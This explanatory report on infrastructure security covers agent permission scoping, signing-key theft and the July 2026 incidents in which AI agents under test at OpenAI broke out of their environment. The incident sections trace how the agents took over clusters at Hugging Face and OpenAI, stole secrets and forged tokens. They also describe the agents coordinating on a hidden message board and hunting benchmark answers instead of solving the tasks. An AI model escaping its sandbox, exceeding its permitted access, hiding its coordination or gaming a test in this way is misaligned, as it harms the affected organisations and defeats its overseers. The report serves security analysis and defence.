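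*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* instead recommends tying permissions to the current task and adjusting them as the task changes. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a version of this on 600 invented office tasks with 15 possible permissions. A small language model, separate from the agent, read each task description and predicted which permissions the task required. Noyan measured the remaining risk relative to granting all 15 permissions, weighting dangerous permissions up to three times as heavily as minor ones.

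Limiting permissions by department removed 27.9% of the risk, and adding the task predictions raised this to 84.4%. The second figure somewhat overstates the benefit because it also counts the removal of permissions that a task needed, which happened in 21% of the test tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must keep this rate below 10%, and no tested setting did. The method also relies on the task description, so an attacker who can alter the description can obtain extra permissions.

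Parkinson and colleagues propose a more gradual system, which they have not yet tested. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, up to a maximum set by its owner. Borrowing uses up a budget, and more powerful permissions use more of it. In their example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The agent can see how much of the budget each option would use, and it can return permissions early.

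Their design also forbids an agent from combining, in a single session, exposure to untrusted material, access to sensitive data and a way to send data out or change outside systems. The price of borrowing a permission is multiplied by 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and by 3 when it has two, and the issuer always refuses the third. Returning a permission doesn't reset the count, because the agent may still remember what it read.

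*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) adds that an agent without access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access or influence another agent that has it. A permission graph for agents should also include arrows for these powers. An administrator who can't predict an agent's tasks can still check that no route leads to cluster administrator from the agent's account or from any permission it might borrow.

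## Shared administrator credentials and signing keys

Shared administrator credentials and signing keys do unusual damage when stolen, and a permission graph of a single cluster can miss both. A shared administrator credential gives control of several systems at once, but each cluster's graph shows an administrator account but not that the same credential works elsewhere. A signing key is the private key a system uses to issue tokens that other systems accept. It may not appear in the graph at all, because it isn't an account and has no permissions of its own.

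An attacker who steals an administrator credential can act as that administrator until someone revokes it, whereas a stolen signing key lets the attacker issue new, valid identities, including tokens for accounts created after the theft.

### Services that hold other systems' credentials

A connector is a service that holds credentials for other systems and passes requests on to them. For example, an internal tool might let engineers or agents query several clusters from one place. A good security reason to build a connector is that users don't each need separate credentials for every system behind it. But the connector must be able to carry out any legitimate request from any of its users, so it tends to have more permissions than any one of them.

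Other services gather credentials in the same way. An access broker must be able to grant engineers temporary access to production systems. A deployment system installs new versions of software, so it can create pods in every cluster it serves. Source-control integrations connect code repositories to build and test tools. Many of them can change the code, and the deployment system may later install those changes in production.

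Companies run separate clusters partly to contain break-ins. Each cluster has its own API server and RBAC rules, so an administrator of the test cluster normally has no rights in production. If a connector uses one administrator identity in both, an intruder who finds its credential in either cluster can control both. At Hugging Face in July 2026, a connector's credential gave the intruding agent administrator access to two clusters within one second, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*.

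Sharing also makes a credential harder to replace. Every system that uses it has to switch at about the same time, and often nobody has a full list of those systems.

### Kubernetes' built-in administrator group

An administrator can normally withdraw the cluster-admin role by deleting the binding that grants it. This doesn't work for system:masters, a group built into Kubernetes. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* explains that Kubernetes gives the group the cluster-admin role by default. Tenable's *5.1.7 Avoid use of system:masters group*, which reproduces a security benchmark, points out that the API server's source code also gives the group unrestricted access, so its members keep that access even if someone deletes every binding that mentions the group.

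Some companies add an authorization webhook, an outside service that decides whether to allow requests to the API server. Kubernetes' maintainers warn that requests from members of the system:masters group never reach the webhook. If a company used a webhook to forbid certain actions in production, a member of the group could still carry them out.

The system:masters group exists because someone has to set up a new cluster before its permission rules are in place. After that, an ordinary binding to cluster-admin gives the same practical power and can be withdrawn. Kubernetes' maintainers advise against adding any users to the group and suggest giving administrators a low-privilege account that can impersonate a more powerful one when necessary, which also helps prevent accidental changes.

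Membership in system:masters is especially dangerous when it comes from a client certificate, a file that proves an identity to the API server and can name the groups it belongs to. Aqua Security notes that Kubernetes has no way to revoke these certificates. A stolen certificate that names system:masters therefore works until it expires or the operators replace the certificate authority that signed it. Replacing the authority takes much more work than revoking one certificate would, because the operators must also replace the other certificates it signed.

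An organisation can also have members it never intended to add. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a provisioning error linked the Hugging Face connector to the group.

### How a signing key produces identities

In most token systems, the issuer signs each token with a private key, and the service that receives the token checks the signature with the matching public key. The public key can't produce signatures, so it is safe to publish.

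*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, lists the fields a token should contain, including the issuer, the user or program it identifies, the service it is meant for, and the period in which it is valid. The signature covers all of these fields, so someone who steals a token can't change the name or extend the expiry date.

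A thief with the private key can fill in a token's fields as they like, including naming an administrator and choosing an expiry date, and can make another token when it expires. They don't have to log in, so a strong password or a second login factor offers no protection. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, discovered in December 2020, attackers compromised administrator accounts on organisations' login systems. They then obtained signing certificates and forged credentials that bypassed multifactor authentication and gave them access to other people's email.

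A token forged with a stolen signing key has a valid signature, so checking the signature won't expose it. An issuer can instead record every token it issues and reject any that isn't in the record. Google rebuilt its identity system to do this as far as possible, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel. The drawback is that services have to consult a central record instead of checking tokens on their own, and the method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's login system.

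### Private keys in ordinary configuration

A program that verifies tokens but doesn't sign them needs only the public key, which issuers commonly publish at a web address. Private keys still end up in programs that don't need them.

Services often receive signing keys they don't need because they share a configuration. Suppose a company has one service that logs users in and twenty that handle their requests. Only the login service needs the private signing key, but if all 21 use the same configuration, they all receive it. On Kubernetes, that configuration may be stored in one secret object, and an account with permission to read the object can read everything in it. One such object at Hugging Face held 136 keys, according to trackr.live. noze reports that the intruder also found a signing key among the cluster's secrets.

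Developers also put keys in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Programs it launches usually inherit these values, and error reports sometimes include them. If a service has a private key in an environment variable and launches an agent's command line without clearing it, the agent can read the key.

Operators may have legitimate reasons to copy a key, such as sharing the load across several machines or keeping a backup in case one fails. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend an inventory that records each key's purpose, where it is stored and when it is due for replacement. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo also warns companies against leaving keys in unsecured storage and tells them to destroy retired keys.

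A few systems sign and verify tokens with the same secret key, so every service that can check a token can also forge one. Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally advise against this, but they acknowledge one advantage, which is that if each pair of issuer and service has its own key, a stolen key affects only that pair. The advantage disappears if the operator gives every service the same key.

### The Microsoft key theft of 2023

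In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board describes the group as affiliated with the Chinese government. The group's victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

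Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, so it should not have worked for government or business email. But at customers' request, Microsoft had listed its consumer and enterprise public keys in one place, without adequately updating the software that services used to tell them apart. As a result, its business email service, Exchange Online, accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, and the attackers could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox. They could also have used the key to get into other applications that accepted it, though Microsoft was confident they had used it only for email.

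Microsoft had also planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed this because it had difficulty securing the consumer system. It rotated consumer keys by hand, and stopped entirely in 2021 after the process contributed to a major cloud outage. The responsible teams received no automated alerts about the age of active keys. The Board concluded that proper rotation would have made the key useless by 2023, and that without the verification error the attackers could not have reached any enterprise customer.

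The State Department noticed the intrusion first, on 15 June, because it had paid for extra logging and written its own rules to detect unusual mailbox access. Microsoft initially suspected stolen credentials or compromised devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices on Microsoft's advice, believing the attackers were stealing tokens from them. Microsoft didn't discover until 26 June that the tokens hadn't come from its identity system.

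Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, including an insider and a quantum computer capable of breaking the encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the attackers had most probably taken the key from a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realised it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the announcement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. When the Board finished its review that month, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the attackers had obtained the key, and no one had established whether they had taken others.

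By 3 July 2023 Microsoft had revoked the key and cleared stored data that would have let services keep accepting it. It had also corrected the verification error, improved its monitoring and replaced other signing keys with new ones from its enterprise infrastructure, which it considered safer. The attackers tried to make more tokens with the old key and failed. Since Microsoft's own systems no longer used that key, any token signed with it was forged, which helped investigators identify the victims.

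### Recovering from a stolen password, token or key

| Stolen item | What the defender must revoke or replace | What expires unaided | What stays valid until someone acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The password and any sessions opened with it | Short-lived tokens from those sessions | The password |
| Short-lived token | Any longer-lived token that can renew it | The stolen token | The ability to renew it, if the thief has that too |
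| Signing key | The key, wherever a service trusts it | Individual forged tokens, on dates the thief chose | The thief's ability to make more |

Changing a stolen password stops new logins, but an intruder who has already logged in may still have a working token. Many services check only the token's signature and dates, so they continue to accept it after the issuer has cancelled it. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend no more than an hour for most access tokens. A refresh token, which a program exchanges for new access tokens, can last longer, and the issuer has to revoke it separately.

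An attacker with a stolen signing key can forge tokens, and changing a password does not invalidate them. The first warning from Microsoft that Congressman Don Bacon noticed was an email prompting him to change his password, which he did.

After a signing key is compromised, the issuer has to create a new key and remove the old public key from its published list, and every service has to stop using its stored copy of the old public key. A service with that key written into its configuration will trust forged tokens until someone edits the configuration. Operators also have to destroy the remaining copies of the old private key, including backups.

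Replacing a stolen signing key is more disruptive than routine replacement. Services normally accept both the old and new keys for a while, so that tokens signed with the old one can expire without interrupting work. After a theft, that overlap gives the thief more time to use the stolen key. Rejecting the old key immediately also invalidates every legitimate token signed with it, which can log out users and stop running jobs. A short outage is still usually the better choice if someone with the key can create administrators.

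Replacing signing keys regularly limits the damage from thefts that nobody notices. The 2025 NIST draft recommended using a signing key for at most 30 days if it serves several customers of a cloud provider, three months if it serves one, and a year in an organisation's own data centre. NIST's *News & Updates* lists the final guide in September 2026.

An attacker who used a stolen signing key to forge an administrator's identity may have created ordinary accounts or copied other credentials, and these will still work after the key is replaced. After its July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials and then began replacing others as a precaution, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

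If Microsoft can't find out how the thief got its signing key, it can't be sure that the replacement is safe. The Cyber Safety Review Board considered this much more serious than losing a key by a known route. Microsoft lacked the logs to determine how the key was stolen, so the Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to their signing keys and keep those logs for at least two years after each key expires.

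## The July 2026 compromises of Hugging Face and OpenAI clusters

Between 11 and 19 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained administrator access to Kubernetes clusters at Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself. No person directed the agents. They used a few software flaws but also relied heavily on node credentials from instance metadata, service accounts with too many permissions, and shared or carelessly stored keys.

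Both companies have published detailed accounts. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026), on 27 July. OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August, which *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises, and released its technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risk, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators had spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour.

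The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In its internal evaluations, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and many agents went looking for the answers instead. They left notes for one another on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's package server, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. OpenAI had designed the test environment to keep agents offline, but some reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions.

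About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). Most of the attack came from agents running an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model that OpenAI sells, with reduced safeguards.

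### Hugging Face: from a dataset worker to the connector

Programs called workers open the datasets that users upload to Hugging Face, for instance to show their first rows. The workers run in pods on a production cluster. An agent needed only an account that could upload datasets to get a worker to open its file. On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' access tokens in a public dataset, checked that they allowed uploads and posted them on the message board for the other agents.

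The next weakness was in the dataset software, which put too few restrictions on uploaded files. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, one flaw caused a worker to return some of its internal files, including production credentials. A second flaw let a dataset's configuration run commands on the worker. OpenAI dates the first confirmed command to 16:07 the same day, and its agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

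From a worker, the agents could reach the instance metadata service and obtain temporary credentials for the node's cloud role. According to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), an agent used those credentials from outside Hugging Face's network at 17:33 to list the company's private networks, clusters and image registries.

The node credentials also let an agent identify itself to Kubernetes as the node. One GPT-5.6 agent gained little access this way. It could look up the node and its own pod, but Kubernetes refused its attempts to list more of the cluster or read secrets.

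An agent running the research model got further by obtaining 24-hour tokens for the service accounts of a storage driver, the software that connects pods to disks. According to trackr.live, the driver's role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster. The cluster also accepted privileged pods, so this permission was enough to take control of nodes. By 19:53 the agent had root access, which is unrestricted control of a Linux machine, and it spread to 11 nodes. Its pods replaced themselves automatically, so deleting them would not have been enough to remove it.

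Six minutes later, at 19:59, the agent opened an internal database with a permanent password it had found in the worker's environment. At 20:23 it read a single secret object that held 136 production keys. One key gave access to Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which connects the company's internal systems. At 21:23 the agent used that key to join a captured node to the network.

The same object contained the credential for an internal connector. Hugging Face had shared this credential across clusters, and a provisioning error had placed it in the system:masters group. The agent reached the connector at 22:43 and became administrator of two clusters within one second. It needed little further escalation because the connector already had this access. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* likewise identifies the credential's wrongful sharing and full administrator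 rights as the weakness.

OpenAI puts the time from running code in one pod to administrator access across clusters at under 13 hours.

The agents also took one of Hugging Face's private signing keys. By 09:50 on 12 July they had used it to forge a token that Hugging Face's internal storage service accepted, and later that day they downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, another security benchmark.

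The agents kept collecting credentials throughout the weekend. They obtained database logins, three types of token for the company's messaging platform, a cloud account key and dozens of keys for other companies' services. They used a stolen key for the code repositories and access to the VPN to copy four private repositories. On 13 July they changed one of the four and opened a draft proposal to merge the change, which set off an automated build. The change never reached production.

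Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, counts 17,613 actions, usually rounded to 17,600, between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. According to noze's daily figures, 4,914 of them (28%) came before 11 July, which was the busiest day, with 7,677. The earlier actions include escaping the test environment, setting up a base in another company's systems and scouting, so the total overstates how much the agents did inside Hugging Face.

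Far fewer actions moved the intrusion forward. *Every credential was a read*, by the access-management software company Delinea, divides the credential chain into twelve steps. In ten, the agent read something, such as a password or a secret, and in the other two it used what it had already read to obtain new tokens. Delinea has a commercial interest in emphasising credentials, but the published sequence largely supports its description. After the first few hours, the agent's progress depended mostly on what each new identity could read.

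### OpenAI: the package server and its signing key

OpenAI says the attack on its own systems was not part of the chain that compromised Hugging Face and did not contribute to it. Both involved Artifactory, OpenAI's package server.

Research workloads shared an Artifactory credential that let agents write files as well as fetch packages. By May, agents were using it to leave messages that agents in supposedly separate containers could read, and they didn't need to exploit a flaw to do so.

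On 26 June, agents used the shared credential and a flaw in how Artifactory renewed tokens to gain administrator rights on the server. They created their own administrator accounts and installed plug-ins that let them run commands. OpenAI discovered this on 5 July, took the server offline and rebuilt it. OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new research workloads, but the agents found further flaws in the rebuilt server.

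From 9 July onwards, according to OpenAI, one of these let an agent replace a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with one it controlled. The agent was trying to get the target machine in its own test to load the replacement, which would have let it run commands there and complete the task. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload fetched or ran the replacement.

The theft of Artifactory's signing key on 13 July had more serious consequences. Agents were able to run code on the Artifactory server through a flaw in how it handled Ruby packages. They had the attack ready by 03:06 but waited for a signal from other agents. By 08:46 they had stolen the key and forged an administrator token. Half an hour later they were listing the server's users, groups and permissions.

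Artifactory needed its key to issue tokens, so OpenAI couldn't have prevented the theft simply by removing a misplaced copy.

### OpenAI: 19 July

The agents could run code inside Artifactory's container, and on 19 July they found that the node running it had a recently published Linux kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362. They used the flaw to escape the container and gain root access to the node, which OpenAI's event log confirms at 15:59. According to OpenAI's Black Hat talk, which Willison quotes, they then obtained cloud credentials from the instance metadata service, exploited service accounts with excessive permissions and collected more credentials. Eventually they became cluster administrator. By 16:35, they had created a privileged pod in OpenAI's managed Kubernetes cluster.

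The largest theft of secrets happened earlier that day, at 14:43, according to the same log. Agents had taken tokens for OpenAI's automated build system from the disk of a compromised worker, and they used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets in a central store. The secrets included Artifactory's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the sensor credentials, but an intruder with them might be able to interfere with defenders' alerts.

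OpenAI's narrative and *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) both describe root access first and the stolen credentials afterwards. In the log, however, the agents read the secrets 76 minutes before the entry confirming root access. Several agents were working at once and sharing credentials, so some may have found another way onto a worker.

The agents also used the stolen credentials to create public load balancers, which pass internet traffic to internal machines. These may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to the internet.

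In a separate test run on the same day, agents running a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, found an encrypted copy of the signing key, what they needed to decrypt it, and code for forging tokens. Earlier agents had left these in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read without logging in. The later agents made a new administrator token, and Artifactory accepted it. They didn't have to repeat the attack of 13 July or know how it had worked.

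OpenAI's report goes from this second run straight to the takeover of the Kubernetes cluster, without making clear which run's agents became cluster administrator. Either way, the key was still valid six days after it was stolen.

At 17:34, an agent solved one of the test's tasks in the intended way, by developing a working exploit. Responders began shutting down the test three minutes later.

### What kinds of weakness the agents used

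| Company | What the agents gained | Weakness | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Ability to upload datasets | Users' tokens in a public dataset | Exposed credential |
| Hugging Face | Code running in a worker | Dataset software acted on hostile files | Software flaw |
| Hugging Face | Node identity | Worker pods could reach instance metadata | Misconfiguration |
| Hugging Face | Broader cluster permissions | Storage driver could create pods in any namespace | Misconfiguration |
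| Hugging Face | Root on nodes | Cluster accepted privileged pods | Misconfiguration |
| Hugging Face | Internal database | Permanent password in the worker's environment | Exposed credential |
| Hugging Face | 136 production keys | One readable secret object held them all | Exposed credential |
| Hugging Face | Administrator on two clusters | Connector shared one administrator credential across clusters | Misconfiguration |
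| Hugging Face | Forged user tokens | Signing key among the stored secrets | Exposed credential |
| OpenAI | Shared access to the package server | Many workloads used one credential | Misconfiguration |
| OpenAI | Administrator on the package server, 26 June | Error in token renewal | Software flaw |
| OpenAI | Signing key, 13 July | Package server ran untrusted code | Software flaw |
| OpenAI | Root on a node, 19 July | Known flaw in the Linux kernel | Software flaw |
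| OpenAI | Cluster administrator, 19 July | Service accounts with too many permissions | Misconfiguration |
| OpenAI | 956 secrets, 19 July | Build-system tokens on a worker's disk | Exposed credential |
| OpenAI | Administrator on the package server again, 19 July | Key material in a cache that required no login | Exposed credential |

Software flaws account for 4 of the 16 steps (25%), while misconfigurations and exposed credentials account for 6 each (37.5%). Only 1 of Hugging Face's 9 steps involved a software flaw, compared with 3 of OpenAI's 7.

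The exact shares depend on how one counts and classifies the steps. Hugging Face's dataset software had separate flaws for reading files and running commands, and counting them separately would give 5 flaws in 17 steps. Including the steps by which agents reached the internet would raise the share of flaws further. Misconfigurations and exposed credentials also overlap. For example, the wrong account had permission to read the secret object.

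OpenAI's agents also used instance metadata, but only after they had root access to the node. A program with root access can normally use the node's identity anyway, so blocking pods from the metadata service would not have stopped them. At Hugging Face, an ordinary worker pod could get the credentials, so a block would have made a difference.

The number of steps in each category doesn't measure its importance. Without the flaw in the dataset software, the agents would have had no foothold from which to exploit the permissions on Hugging Face's cluster. But that flaw gave them control of only a worker. The storage driver, the secret object and the connector let them go on to compromise several clusters, and a software patch would have fixed none of the three.

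### Where the two accounts differ

The sources disagree most clearly about how many Hugging Face clusters came under administrator control. trackr.live quotes Hugging Face's figure of two. The damage summary in OpenAI's report lists administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and a privileged pod in another, but elsewhere the report refers to administrative and host-level access across "multiple" clusters. Hugging Face wrote in its first disclosure that the intruder had moved into "several" clusters.

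The two accounts may differ partly because the companies counted different things. OpenAI describes its agent using the connector to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations and take a read-only inventory of a cluster. Hugging Face appears to have counted the clusters where the credential made the agent an administrator. Because the credential belonged to system:masters, the agent's access was not limited to reading, even if it only read. Hugging Face's number is therefore the better guide to the blast radius.

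The figures for individual machines also differ. OpenAI reports root access on "at least one" production node, whereas Hugging Face's timeline, as Intelliway relates it, lists 11. OpenAI's wording is compatible with 11 but suggests far fewer. The figure of 41 counts workers, which are programs, and several can run on one node. Sabin calls them 41 servers, which implies more compromised machines than the two companies' figures establish.

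The companies also describe different routes to root access on a node. Hugging Face says the agent created new privileged pods, while OpenAI says it entered a privileged workload that was already running. Both accounts could be true, since many agents were active and copied one another's methods.

The two accounts also differ on timing. Hugging Face's timeline shows an agent reading a service account token and probing the cluster at 10:10 on 11 July, almost six hours before the first command that OpenAI can confirm. The earlier flaw, which exposed a worker's files, may explain part of this gap. Hugging Face says the agent used the connector at 22:43, but OpenAI says the agent read the connector's credential shortly before midnight.

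These differences affect the most widely quoted measure of speed. The period from 10:10 to 22:43 lasted 12 hours and 33 minutes, which fits the figure of under 13 hours. But the escalation took 6 hours and 36 minutes if measured from OpenAI's first confirmed command at 16:07 to Hugging Face's time for the connector, 22:43. Thirteen hours may overstate how long the agents took once they could run commands.

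### Why the alerts didn't stop the agents

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and found agents reaching the internet without permission. Jackson and Ford count this as an early missed chance to spot the activity.

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool warned of a port sweep, in which a program checks many network addresses to see which services respond. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and concluded, largely correctly, that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.

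OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. In a test that asks agents to attack software, network scanning may have looked like normal behaviour. By then the agents had been administrators of Artifactory for less than a day, and their first confirmed use of a plug-in to run commands there was on 29 June. Stopping the test on 27 June could have prevented that and much of what followed.

The agents kept using Artifactory so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. An alert on 5 July led responders to the unauthorised administrator account and the plug-ins, and this time they acted. However, they treated the problem mainly as a compromised server, because the leaders responsible for incident detection and response had not understood how significant the message board was. The repairs dealt with the server and its flaws but not with agents working together to get around the test's limits. OpenAI resumed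 its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again within minutes of midnight that night.

OpenAI's report mentions no alert at the time for either the signing key theft on 13 July or the attack on Hugging Face. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI didn't suspect its own agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data.

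The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 on 19 July, when the monitoring tool detected unusual identity-related requests from accounts associated with Artifactory. The alert was accurate and came before the worst of the damage, but responders didn't begin stopping the test until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read the 956 secrets, took over the node and created their privileged pods.

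OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face intrusion almost by accident. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because an intruder had stolen them, and its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The same day, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that they had used for messages.

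About two-thirds of the recorded actions at Hugging Face took place on Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July. The company's detection system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, identified the compromise by connecting several of them. Hugging Face then improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that alerts had not reliably done so over the weekend.

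Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack log with language models, but the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attackers' commands because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from intruders. It then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

### What the agents did not affect

OpenAI reports that the breach did not affect its customers' data or the operation or availability of its products. The agents broke into research infrastructure, which is separate from the systems that serve customers.

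Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, the applications it hosts for users. It also checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. Other organisations download and run these, so an altered package could have spread the compromise to them. When Hugging Face published these findings on 16 July, it was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data. OpenAI later confirmed in a report that the agents had copied at least some private data, including the CyberGym file from a user's account.

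The agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, but Modal confirmed that its platform had not been compromised and that customers remained isolated from one another. The agents used a previously leaked login to store stolen data and attack tools in an account at a storage service that OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI found no sign that they had reached anything there beyond that account.

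## Which misconfigurations are common at AI labs

The July 2026 attacks revealed a good deal about two companies' clusters, but it is harder to tell whether other AI labs have the same weaknesses. Labs publish few security audits, and there seems to be no public count of how many have service accounts with enough permissions to take over a cluster.

The best evidence that a lab had a weakness is an incident report from the lab itself, since its staff can read their own logs and have little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake. Internet scans are weaker evidence because, although they cover far more machines, they usually don't reveal who owns a machine or whether it is a decoy. Academic studies of configuration files have clearer methods, but they mostly examine files that developers have published, which may not be in use anywhere. Vendors' surveys need the most caution, because vendors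 sell remedies for the problems they report and often leave out the sample size.

### What organisations have disclosed

METR, one of the two groups that investigated OpenAI's agents, holds credentials that attackers want because it evaluates AI models, some of them before release. METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own from earlier in the year and called both near-misses.

In March, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal machine rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately put the machine's dashboard on the internet, behind a Google login, but a flaw in the dashboard's AI-written code silently turned the login check off. For several days anyone could use the dashboard. An attacker found it and asked an agent for the key to its model provider, which the agent gave. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model access, which the model's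 developer had given METR for free.

METR says nobody noticed the theft because its staff run such large evaluations that heavy use looked normal, and because they were used to spurious error messages from model providers. Its credits were free, so no bill drew attention, and at the time METR couldn't set a spending limit on that key. Most AI labs probably have the same difficulty telling theft from research.

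In May, METR received a tip that attackers were targeting it. They were probing its public systems for weaknesses, making heavy use of agents. At about the same time, METR had accidentally left a database query endpoint open on the website where it publishes records of its tests. A bug also made unpublished results accessible, some of which came from non-public models and should not have been in the database. METR took the endpoint down in its first response but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent researcher eventually found and reported. The attackers had tried the endpoint in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or obtained anything private.

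In July, OpenAI's agents broke into an application hosted on Modal. According to Modal, the application was designed to compile and run code from anyone, and a customer had put it at a public address without authentication. Modal says it never leaves sandboxes open in this way by default. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) quotes a Modal statement that the customer's code "had a vulnerability", but "misconfiguration" seems the better word for a program that ran strangers' code as intended. Modal doesn't name the customer in its note, so the case can't count as evidence about labs.

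On 31 March 2026, one of OpenAI's automated build jobs downloaded and ran a release of Axios, a widely used programming library, into which attackers had put malicious code. The job had access to the certificate that marks OpenAI's Mac applications as genuine. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) attributes the incident to a "misconfiguration" involving two settings. The job identified an outside component by a label that can be moved to new code instead of by an exact version, and it didn't require new packages to reach a minimum age before use. OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably hadn't obtained the certificate, but it replaced it anyway and told Mac users to update their applications.

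Anthropic exposed internal material twice within a week in March 2026. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to query the system behind the company's website. That system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Anthropic attributed the exposure to "human error" in the configuration and said it hadn't involved core infrastructure, customer data or security architecture. A second article by Nolan (2026), days later, reported that Anthropic had accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool.

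None of these accounts describes a lab's Kubernetes permissions. For those, the July attacks remain by far the most detailed public evidence.

### AI software that has no login by default

Some weaknesses come with the software. Ray, a system for spreading computation over many machines, has a dashboard with no login, so anyone who can reach it can submit a job. Its maintainers say this is safe because Ray is meant to run in a strictly controlled network. *InferD* (2026), a paper on decoy AI servers, describes other software for running models whose developers also assume a trusted network and leave it to the operator to provide one.

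Many operators have left their Ray clusters exposed. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe two waves of attacks on such clusters. Their employer, the security company Oligo, disclosed the first in March 2024 and found the second in November 2025. The attackers mostly wanted computing power for mining cryptocurrency, but they also stole credentials. SecurityWeek reports that the compromised machines held tokens and cloud credentials, and in some cases proprietary models. An exposed Ray cluster would be a promising first step in an escalation chain for an attacker who wanted more than free computing power.

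Public databases list Ray's behaviour as a vulnerability, though its maintainers dispute this. No patched version exists, so operators have to take exposed clusters off the internet themselves.

The number of exposed clusters is uncertain. Lumelsky and Elbaz say it rose from a few thousand in early 2024 to more than 230,000, but the same article also gives "over 200,000" and a tenfold increase, which don't quite match those figures. They say many of the servers belong to startups and research labs, but don't name any. They also acknowledge that some are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

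Decoys can greatly inflate such counts. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported on a scan that found more than 240,000 apparent servers for Confluence, a workplace document system, of which only about 4,000 were genuine. At the same ratio, 230,000 apparent Ray servers would include fewer than 4,000 real ones, though nobody has shown that Ray's figures are inflated as badly.

A second company's scans give another reason for doubt. Censys (2026) found 43 AI tools exposed at over 294,000 internet addresses, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. The October figure is lower than Oligo's November count for Ray alone. Ray may not be among the 43 tools, but estimates this far apart show at most the direction of change. Censys's total also isn't a count of misconfigurations, because an exposed tool may require a login.

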